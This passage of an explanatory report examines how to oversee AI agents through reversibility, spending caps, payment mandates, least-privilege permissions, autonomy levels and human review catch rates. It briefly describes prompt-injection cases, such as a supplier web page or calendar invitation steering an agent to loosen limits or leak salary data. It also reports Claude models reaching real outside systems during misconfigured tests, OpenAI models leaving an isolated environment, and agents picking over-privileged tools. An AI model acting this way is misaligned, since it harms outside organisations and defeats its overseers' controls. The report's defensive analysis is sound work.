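The reply also depends on how many actions people can make recoverable. *Parallax* makes the strongest claim, that with snapshots no action within the system's own control is truly irreversible, but it still calls for human approval of irreversible actions that affect the outside world. Such actions may be common. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 333 of 536 tools change nothing, but 115 of the 203 that do are classed as irreversible in the draft ratings. These figures don't show how often agents use each tool.

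Few agent systems can undo much of what they do so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works on agents, and ways to reverse outside effects such as payments were rarer still. Zhai and colleagues point out that better models won't solve this, because planning cannot unsend an email. Someone has to change the tools, as Railway did within days of the PocketOS deletion. When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues would limit the damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

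## Spending limits and privilege: capping what an agent can do

If the manager puts $1,000 on a prepaid card and gives the office agent no other way to pay, the agent cannot spend more than $1,000. The manager can rely on that limit without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. Credentials can limit harm in the same way, because an agent that cannot open the payroll folder cannot leak its contents, even if it badly misreads its instructions.

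Limits on spending and privilege (what the agent can read, change or reach) bound the worst outcome instead of estimating the likely one. In the rule for deciding whether to review an action, a cap of *W* limits the loss *L* to at most *W*, so the expected loss is at most *pW*. Software outside the agent, such as the bank's or the file server's, enforces the cap, so it holds even if the agent loses track of the limit or was never told about it.

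But each cap covers only one kind of loss, and a spending limit does not protect the confidential price list.

### Limits per payment, per payee and per period

An agent with a $50 limit per payment and no limit on the total can spend $20,000 in 400 payments. At one payment every ten seconds, that takes about 67 minutes. If the manager adds a limit per payee and a total budget, the most the agent can spend is

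min(n × m, k × q, B)

Here *n* is the number of payments, *m* is the limit per payment, *k* is the number of payees the agent may pay, *q* is the limit per payee, and *B* is the budget. The table shows how much an agent could spend in one month with up to 400 payments.

| Limits in force | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| $50 per payment | $20,000 |
| $50 per payment and $300 per payee, with any payee allowed | $20,000 |
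| $50 per payment and $300 per payee, with three approved payees | $900 |
| $50 per payment and $1,000 in total | $1,000 |

The limit per payee makes no difference in the second row because the agent can pay 400 different firms once each. The limit works only with a list of approved payees.

A limit on each payment stops an agent from ordering 400 boxes of paper at once, while a limit on total spending stops it from ordering 40 boxes every day. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that could place 40 overpriced orders because its 50,000-rupee limit applied to each order separately. A monthly limit of 200,000 rupees would have stopped it after four orders of the maximum size.

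A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment, because the software has to track what the agent has already spent. If a $1,000 monthly budget resets at midnight on the last day of the month, the agent can spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. A rolling 30-day total avoids this. Sub-agents can also exceed the budget if they check the balance at the same moment. If 20 of them each see $1,000 available and place a $150 order, they spend $3,000 in total. To prevent this, the software has to set the money aside when it approves an order, before it answers the next request.

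### A payment rule that depends on the fraud rate

European payment law already combines a limit per payment with a running total. Banks and other payment providers must normally apply strong customer authentication, which checks two independent things, such as a password and possession of a phone. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets them skip this check for remote payments, such as online card purchases, of up to €30. The exemption ends once the customer's payments since the last check exceed either €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the provider uses. The choice of limit matters most for small payments, since a hundred payments of €1 would stay within the €100 total but exceed the limit of five.

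Another exemption allows larger payments, but only for providers with little fraud. The table gives the limits for remote card payments.

| Largest payment without the check | Highest permitted fraud rate | Average fraud loss on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The last column is the product of the first two, assuming that fraud is equally common in payments of every size. It is the *pL* of the review rule, and it stays at 15 cents or less although the payments differ by a factor of five. The provider must also screen each payment for signs of fraud as it happens. If its fraud rate stays above the permitted level for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption for payments of that size.

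The amounts may change. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, under which the European Banking Authority would draft new standards for authentication and its exemptions.

A firm could set an agent's limits in the same way, starting low and raising them as the agent gets more orders right. The $150 limit is based on an error rate of one order in 75. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, the office manager would need to see 224 correct orders in a row, which would take about 75 jobs at three orders per job.

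The precedent is incomplete, however, because strong authentication establishes only that the right customer is paying. An authorized agent that buys the wrong thing would pass authentication, so the payment system must also check what the customer allowed the agent to buy.

### Recording what the user authorized

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts this information in signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out what happens when the user won't be there to approve the purchase:

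1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that contain the user's limits. The user approves them on a trusted screen, which no language model may control.
2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout with the exact items and price.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and attaches the open ones.
4. The merchant compares the purchase with the limits on what the agent may buy. The company that holds the user's payment details compares the payment with the limits on spending, and releases a payment credential only if they match.

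These checks must run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the available limits, and the table shows how they apply to the office agent.

| Limit | Example | What the software has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | At most $150 per payment | The amount of this payment |
| Allowed payees | Three named suppliers | Who receives this payment |
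| Execution date | December 1 to 31 | The date of this payment |
| Recurrence | On demand, at most 12 times | When the agent used the mandate before |
| Budget | $1,000 in total | Everything the agent has spent under the mandate |

Twelve payments of $150 would come to $1,800, so the budget is what caps the loss at $1,000. Software can check the first three limits from the payment alone, but it needs a history for the other two.

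Version 0.2 leaves some problems unsolved. Under the specification, an agent is not to present an open mandate again unless the last attempt was rejected, so that it can't make several purchases with one approval. But other parts of the protocol are designed for the possibility that the agent may be an attacker, so the company checking the mandate would need its own record of past use to enforce this rule. The specification also doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

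The units are also inconsistent. The specification defines the top of an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget example is 1000.00 with US dollars as the currency, but the specification doesn't define whether the number counts dollars or cents. Software that reads it as cents would stop the agent at $10. Reading a figure in cents as dollars would let the agent spend 100 times what the user intended.

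AP2 is still becoming an industry standard. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that Google was transferring ownership to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Kaushik, the association's chief technology officer, says Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, a related system for proving what a user approved. According to the FIDO Alliance, a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using both as a starting point for its own specifications. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers purchases by agents, includes AP2 mandates as an optional extension that works only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it.

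Other groups are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already make real purchases, but companies hesitate when the stakes are high.

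### Least privilege and permission for one task

Money is easy to cap because every payment has an amount. For everything else, security engineers rely on least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Those permissions are usually access scopes, which are labels such as "files.read" or "email.send" attached to a credential.

Permission scopes are coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that "files.read" doesn't record which documents a task needs or when the task is over, and "email.send" doesn't limit who may receive the email. A credential can also stay valid after it is no longer needed. If the manager cancels an order halfway through, the agent's permission to pay may still be valid for another hour.

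The alternative is a permission written for one task. In the review's example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The permission covers that destination, that date and a maximum price of $1,500. The agent finds a flight for $847, and the software allows the payment. It would refuse a $1,600 ticket or a flight to Osaka. However, it would also allow a $1,400 flight to Tokyo, because the permission doesn't require the cheapest flight. The cap is $653 above the fare the agent found, and nobody could have known that fare before the search.

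The review would apply least privilege at five levels. For the office agent, they come down to these questions:

- Can the agent see the deletion tool at all?
- Does the current step require it?
- Which file does the agent want to delete?
- How much of a file's contents does a tool return to the model?
- If the agent starts a sub-agent, which of its permissions does the sub-agent get?

Agents do not reliably limit their own privileges. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between tools with more or less privilege. Six of the 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. The paper attributes this partly to agents planning without information about privilege, since they usually learn of a limit only when something blocks them. General-purpose agents are also hard to restrict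 in advance because the same agent may file invoices and later book travel. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more as needed.

### How Progent checks a tool call

*Progent* (2025) presents a system that enforces permissions of this kind without changing the model. Suppose the manager asks the office agent to reorder paper:

1. The developer wraps the agent's tools in Progent's software, so that every call passes through it.
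2. The developer adds general rules for all jobs, such as a ban on deleting anything from the contracts folder.
3. When the manager's request arrives, a language model can draft rules for this job. They might allow orders of up to 50 boxes from three suppliers.
4. The agent proposes a call. The software compares the tool's name and the details of the call with the rules, and either lets it through or blocks it and takes a fallback action.
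5. After each result, a language model can decide whether the rules need to change, and rewrite them if so.

An order for 400 boxes fails at the fourth step because it exceeds the limit of 50. Nobody has to estimate how likely the agent is to make that mistake. If the manager wanted 40 boxes and the agent ordered 50, the order would go through, but ten spare boxes would probably do the firm little harm.

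Unlike the fourth step, the fifth doesn't give the same answer every time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that instructions planted in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen the rules. If text on a supplier's web page leads the model to raise the limit to 500 boxes, the software will allow 400. The paper adds that rules written by hand are error-prone, although Progent includes tools that look for invalid or overlapping ones. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from giving the manager false information in its final answer.

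Software that refused every call would block every attack, so such a system can't be judged only by the attacks it blocks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes also measuring how often a system refuses legitimate work, how much delay it adds and how often it interrupts people. It notes that researchers have not agreed on a common set of measures.

Permissions limit the damage even when someone has misled the agent. In another of the review's examples, a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request for the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address. For this task, the assistant may read the calendar but not open personnel records or send email, so the software blocks both steps whether or not it recognizes the request as an attack.

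A check's location affects what it can do. Software at the email service can detect a valid credential and an outside recipient, but not that the idea of sending the email came from an invitation, so it must either allow or refuse all outside email. Software next to the agent can trace where the idea came from, but a sub-agent that calls the email service directly would bypass it. The review therefore recommends checks in both places.

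### Three tiers of permission

The same review proposes three risk tiers, each with its own way of granting authority. The table applies them to the office agent's 223 actions. The review doesn't mention moving files, so putting that action in the middle tier is a judgment.

| Tier | How the system grants authority | The office agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Low: reading | The agent uses a narrow credential, and the system keeps a log | Reading 120 messages |
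| Medium: other operations | The service checks both the agent's and the user's authority at each call | Moving 60 attachments |
| High: messages to outsiders, payments, deletions, changes to permissions, software releases | The owner approves again | Sending 25 replies, deleting 15 files, placing 3 orders |

The manager would have to approve 43 actions instead of 223. At $1 per review, that costs $43. The three mistakes that could hurt the firm (the deleted contract, the leaked price list and the oversized order) are all among the 43.

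Within the top tier, though, the sorting is crude. A $3 order needs approval just like a $3,000 one, and a thank-you email needs it just like an email with a price list attached. A spending limit could let small orders through without approval. The review also describes a finer risk score based on the data involved, whether outside content influenced the request, and whether the agent's behavior is unusual. Under that scheme, some prohibitions would apply whatever the score, such as a ban on sending personal data to outsiders without approval.

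The bottom tier causes more difficulty. It assumes that reading is low-risk, and that depends on what the agent reads.

### Why counting permissions doesn't work

Counting an agent's permissions can be a misleading way to decide how closely to supervise it. Suppose one agent has 12 permissions that let it create, rename and color-code events in a shared calendar, while another has a single read-only permission that covers the company's mailbox. The first can disrupt people's schedules, but the second can expose every contract, complaint and salary discussion that anyone has emailed, as well as any passwords for other systems. A manager who supervised only agents with more than ten permissions would leave the more dangerous one unsupervised.

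The label "read-only" describes what the agent can do to the data, not where the data can go afterwards. As in the example of the price list and the web address, a leak needs both something to read and a way to send it out. If an agent can read *r* sources and send information through *s* outlets, there are *r* × *s* routes by which something could leak:

| Readable sources | Outlets | Permissions | Routes |
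|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

All three agents have nine permissions. Counting routes is better, but it still treats a public brochure like a confidential contract.

Several agents can also complete a route together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions combine across a company's agents. For example, one agent may be able to read personnel files but not send email, while another can send email but not read the files. Each looks safe when reviewed separately, but if the first can pass notes to the second, together they can email out the contents of the files.

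Data can also leave the company's systems as an inference rather than in its original form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes an assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data, all of which it was permitted to read, and works out a relationship that no single source revealed. The review compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits the total an agent may learn based on its task. Only two partially address the problem.

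A more basic problem is that a threshold needs an order from less to more, and permissions have only a partial one. Permission to read every folder includes permission to read one folder, but permission to read the mailbox and permission to edit the calendar can't be ranked this way because neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), which examines this problem, notes that one benchmark of agents' tool choices excludes cases where it is unclear which tool has more privilege, although a real operator still has to decide them.

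MiniScope, a system that selects permissions for agents, fills the gaps in the order by giving permissions a cost. In its simplest form, this kind of problem is to choose the set of permissions that minimizes

Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

while still allowing every action the task needs. Here *wⱼ* is the cost assigned to permission *j*, and *xⱼ* is 1 if the agent gets it and 0 if not. Suppose the office agent needs a supplier's phone number, which is in both the address book and an old email. If reading the address book costs 2 and reading the mailbox costs 10, the software grants the address book. If someone assigns both a cost of 5, the two choices tie and the software may pick either one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope's description does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. The costs do produce a single number, but someone has to judge how bad it would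 be to lose each kind of data. That is the same judgment about expected harm that the count was supposed to avoid.

### When an agent can reach more than the records show

Operators usually determine an agent's privilege from a record, such as a list of scopes or a setting that marks a test machine as offline. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its records was wrong. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organizations during tests. The tests used fictional targets in an environment run by a partner company, Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected, and neither company knew.

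In its September assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search because it overlooked some of the transcripts with internet access. The same partner had built all four tests. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Anthropic also criticized the models' behavior, but it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

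The wrong record hid a danger and also led Anthropic to relax other protections. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards included in released versions, so that the tests could measure their full capabilities. Anthropic's July report says this is safe only if the test is properly contained. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. A hazard parameter is supposed to justify looser oversight when privilege is low, and Anthropic applied the same reasoning to models whose privilege was not low.

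Reviewing a sample of the runs afterwards would probably not have exposed the problem. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Testing the connection before a run would have taken much less work and been more likely to find the fault.

A configuration record states an agent's intended limits but doesn't measure what the agent can actually do. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, since an instruction still applies when the configuration is wrong. It has added software that blocks an action and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets internet access during a test.

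That last measure is necessary because an agent's reach can change after the check. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, several of its models got out of a test environment that was isolated at the start, so a correct check before the run would not have been enough.

A small firm can measure reach directly too. Before the office agent's first job, the manager could use its credentials to try to open the payroll folder, email an outside address and place a $151 order. If any attempt succeeds, the agent has more privilege than the manager thought. If all three fail, the manager has confirmed those limits, though there may be other routes that nobody thought to try.

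## Autonomy levels: grading the agent instead of the action

An autonomy level grades how much an agent does without a person, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas spending limits and permissions restrict what the agent can do.

Many of these scales resemble the levels of driving automation. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares those levels with similar scales for medical robots and AI. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but a person is still driving. A Level 3 car drives itself while a person stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car provides its own fallback, and a Level 5 car can do so in any environment. The idea predates self-driving cars, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote control of undersea equipment.

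The driving levels depend on the role designers intend for the human, whatever the human does. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control but still has the role of driver. Similarly, a manager who approves an agent's requests without reading them still has the role of approver.

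### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The table shows how they apply to the small firm's office agent.

| Level and role | What the user controls | The office agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | The whole plan and every decision | Drafts a reply when the manager asks for one |
| 2: Collaborator | Can edit the plan, divide up the tasks and take over the agent's work | Files invoices while the manager answers difficult suppliers |
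| 3: Consultant | Can pause the agent, give advice and request changes, but may be unable to take over | Plans the job and asks which suppliers matter most |
| 4: Approver | Can approve or refuse certain actions and help when the agent is stuck | Does the whole job but asks before paying |
| 5: Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | Does the whole job and makes every decision |

The model, tools and environment can be the same at every level. In the paper's main example, a user wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI. A Level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. A Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it, while a Level 5 agent writes the report without asking.

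Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and what its tools let it do. For example, a very capable agent may have to ask before every step, and an agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision.

Real products are harder to grade. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information to apply the levels to 30 widely used products. ChatGPT Agent ranged from Level 2 to Level 4, and Perplexity's browser agent Comet from Level 4 to Level 5. HubSpot's Breeze was at Levels 1 to 3 while a business set up an agent, but at Level 5 once events such as a database change could start that agent automatically. A grade for Breeze would therefore mean little unless it specified the stage. Four of the 30 products had no documented way to stop them. If they really can't be stopped, they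 are beyond Level 5, where the user still has an off-switch.

### Certificates that others could rely on

A company that buys an agent, or connects its own agent to someone else's, may not know how much human involvement the other developer built in. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to provide this information:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher.
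2. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a digital certificate with the maximum level for that combination of model, prompts, tools and environment.
4. If the developer changes any of these, the certificate needs renewing.

The last step would matter for the office agent if it gained a tool that edits the accounts. The agent would then face more situations in which it should ask for approval, so its old test results might not apply.

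A certificate alone would not show a manager which actions an agent will ask about. A Level 4 agent asks before taking "consequential" actions, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble identifying them. Two certified agents could classify the deletion of 15 apparent duplicates differently, and the manager would learn this only from the details of the tests.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as Level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it fails, a person provides the kind of help a Level 4 user would give, then a Level 3 user, and so on until it passes.

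Under this test, poor work can look like restraint. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and an agent that never asks for help gets 70% of tasks right. If advice from a person raises its score to 90%, the test would place it at Level 3. But outside the test, it would work without asking for help and get 30% of its tasks wrong. A certificate meant to guarantee a maximum level needs evidence that the agent will stop and ask, as well as evidence that it does better with help.

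### Reading autonomy from the code

Cihon and colleagues tried a cheaper method that does not require running the agent. They inspected the orchestration code, which connects a language model to its tools and controls what happens after each step. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, on two attributes for the impact an agent could have and three for oversight.

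| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications with the highest score | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Impact: environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host computer | 7 | 0.60 |
| Oversight: orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
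| Oversight: human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Some autonomy scores are easy to read. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has three values: always, never, or only when deciding whether to stop. An inspector can look up the setting without judging how the agent behaves.

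Scoring impact separately also reveals differences that a single level would hide. Five of the ten applications had the highest score on all three of actions, environment and human involvement. Another, Dream Team, could also run any code without consulting the user, but only inside a container that kept it from directly changing the host computer. It would look as dangerous as the other five if it were graded on human involvement alone.

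Agreement was lowest on actions, the attribute most directly related to harm. Developers can add their own tools, so the framework's settings don't show everything an application can do. Human involvement has a similar problem. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. The answer may depend on what the clicks do. Feng and colleagues add that code inspection doesn't show how users and agents interact, so they would use it only as a preliminary check.

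### Why the level cannot set its own threshold

A rule that uses an agent's autonomy level to decide how much oversight it needs is circular, because the level itself depends on the oversight. On the five-point scale in *Recursive Governance* (2026), 5 means that nobody reviews individual actions and 3 means that a person reviews the logs daily. If a firm requires daily log reviews for every agent at 5, each agent drops to 3 once the reviews begin, and the rule no longer requires them. If the firm then stops the reviews, the agents return to 5.

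*Recursive Governance* also gives each agent an impact score from 1 to 10, which helps, but some of the circularity remains. One example of a 10 is an agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. Adding a confirmation step would therefore lower both the impact score and the autonomy score, even though a bad trade that got through would cost just as much.

An agent's autonomy level describes the outcome of the rule for deciding whether to review an action, *p* × *L* × *d* > *c*, but not the probability of harm (*p*) or the size of the loss (*L*). At most firms, agents do different work from one another, so a high level is a less useful warning than it would be if they all did the same work with the same tools. In that case, the agents with the least human involvement would probably cause the most unreviewed harm.

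Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore grade autonomy and agency separately. Their agency scale goes from a model that can only discuss what it is given, through read-only access and reversible changes, to final submissions and payments. Two of their examples are near opposite corners:

- An "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It has high autonomy but can't change any official record.
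- A "supertool" updates a database or sends a formal notice when a person tells it to. It has low autonomy, but its actions may be irreversible.

A threshold on autonomy would select the monitor but not the supertool, although one wrong instruction to the supertool could do far more damage. Feng and colleagues give a less extreme example. An agent that needs a single approval to earn money has a lower autonomy level than one that can earn money by itself, but the two may be about equally risky.

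The circularity disappears if a higher level triggers something other than more human review. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* would apply stricter governance controls at higher levels, which could include a lower spending limit or more testing before deployment. These controls would not change the agent's level. A level can also help determine who pays for an accident. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, from interface, proposes levels for that purpose and uses UK law on automated vehicles as its case study.

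### Choosing a level after assessing the risk

Levels can also serve as targets, which people choose after they have assessed the risk some other way. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how this works at ExxonMobil. They object that Feng's levels come with no procedure for assessing an agent's capability or the consequences of choosing each level. Their own procedure has four steps:

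1. Reviewers grade what the agent can do, from C1 (such as recognizing patterns) to C5 (running an entire operation). This sets the highest level of autonomy they may consider.
2. They use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable. They consider the possible impact, whether anyone can undo the actions, and who is accountable.
3. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level.
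4. If it is too high even at A1, where a person calls on the agent for each task, the developers must redesign the system.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its capability is C4, so it could pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision. The company holds it at A3, where a person monitors it and approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice (A2). Its conclusions are hard to check against independent data, and nobody can undo a decision about equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

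Reversibility and potential damage determine both decisions, and the levels record the result. That record is still useful because an auditor who finds the data system starting repair jobs without approval can tell that it has exceeded its permission. But Zheng and colleagues report no accident rates and have not yet studied how consistently different reviewers assign the levels.

The advice-only system also depends on engineers noticing when the advice is wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) suggests that expecting them to notice may be optimistic. In a trial with 50 professional analysts, Anthropic randomly assigned which option an AI agent would favor, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The analysts officially made the decisions, but the agent strongly influenced their choices.

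### Risk and autonomy in a million tool calls

If autonomy and risk nearly always rose together, a firm could use one as a proxy for the other despite these objections. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most direct evidence. It covers 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers of the company's public API. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

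| Group of similar calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding backdoors that steal API keys in ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

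A firm that reviewed every group with an autonomy score above 7 would check the meeting reminders but not the chemicals or the medical records. These groups show that some low-autonomy work is riskier than some high-autonomy work, but they come from Anthropic's lists of extremes, so they can't show how closely risk and autonomy scores match across all calls. Anthropic also found a few groups with both high risk and high autonomy, though it believes many of the riskiest were security tests. It couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

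About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, while about 270,000 had no apparent human involvement. Reviewing only the apparently irreversible calls would therefore take about one thirty-fourth as many reviews as checking every call an agent seemed to make alone.

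The 0.8% figure may not apply to other work, because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. If emails to suppliers also count, the office agent's 25 replies alone make up 11% of its 223 actions.

People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may both attempt harder tasks and give agents more independence. Whatever the reason, the amount of oversight people chose was not a reliable guide to how much the task needed.

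Anthropic could follow complete sessions only in Claude Code, its coding agent. Half of all turns, the periods in which Claude works before stopping, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They didn't jump when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. These turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled or people returned to more routine work after the holidays.

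People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, people did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A rule that required closer oversight whenever someone turned off approvals would most affect users who already interrupted more often.

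Still, people don't always interrupt an agent for safety reasons. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Agents also affect their own level of autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The same settings can produce different amounts of human involvement, depending on how often the agent asks.

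Several limits apply to all these figures:

- They cover only Anthropic's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Claude did the scoring, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In validation tests, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper estimate on that account. Some customers may also have reviewed work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.
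- Anthropic scored API calls one at a time, so it couldn't detect harm that built up over several harmless-looking steps.
- Jobs with many calls count more heavily than jobs with few.

### What has changed since February

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use. The estimate is based on downloads, so it doesn't show how often agents called each tool. If it is roughly right, agents now have many more ways to do damage. An autonomy level would not reflect this change, because a Level 4 agent that gains a payment tool is still at Level 4.

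Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In Feng's terms, the same person could be a collaborator on the plan and little more than an observer of the work. Agents took about five actions per prompt for novices at the task and 12 for experts.

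In February, Claude Code asked new users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans would default from August 14 to an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to approve actions again. A rise in automatic approval after August 14 may therefore reflect the new default rather than growing trust.

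Auto mode also fits poorly into the five levels. Software does most of the approving, so the user is no longer a Level 4 approver. But the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent, which a Level 5 observer can't do.

People may also stop supervising agents because they run out of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. An agent designed for Level 4 is still graded Level 4 when its approver falls behind, just as the inattentive motorist is still the driver.

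## What human reviewers catch when a threshold sends them requests

A threshold determines only which actions a person sees. How much harm that prevents depends on the catch rate, the *d* in *p* × *L* × *d* > *c*. Most of the examples so far have assumed that reviewers stop half of the harmful actions they see. Measured rates range from about one in seven to three in four, depending on how many requests people have already answered, how rare the harmful ones are and what each request shows.

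### One dangerous command per session

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

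Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so a person who also checked everything it allowed would have caught only about 5% of its misses.

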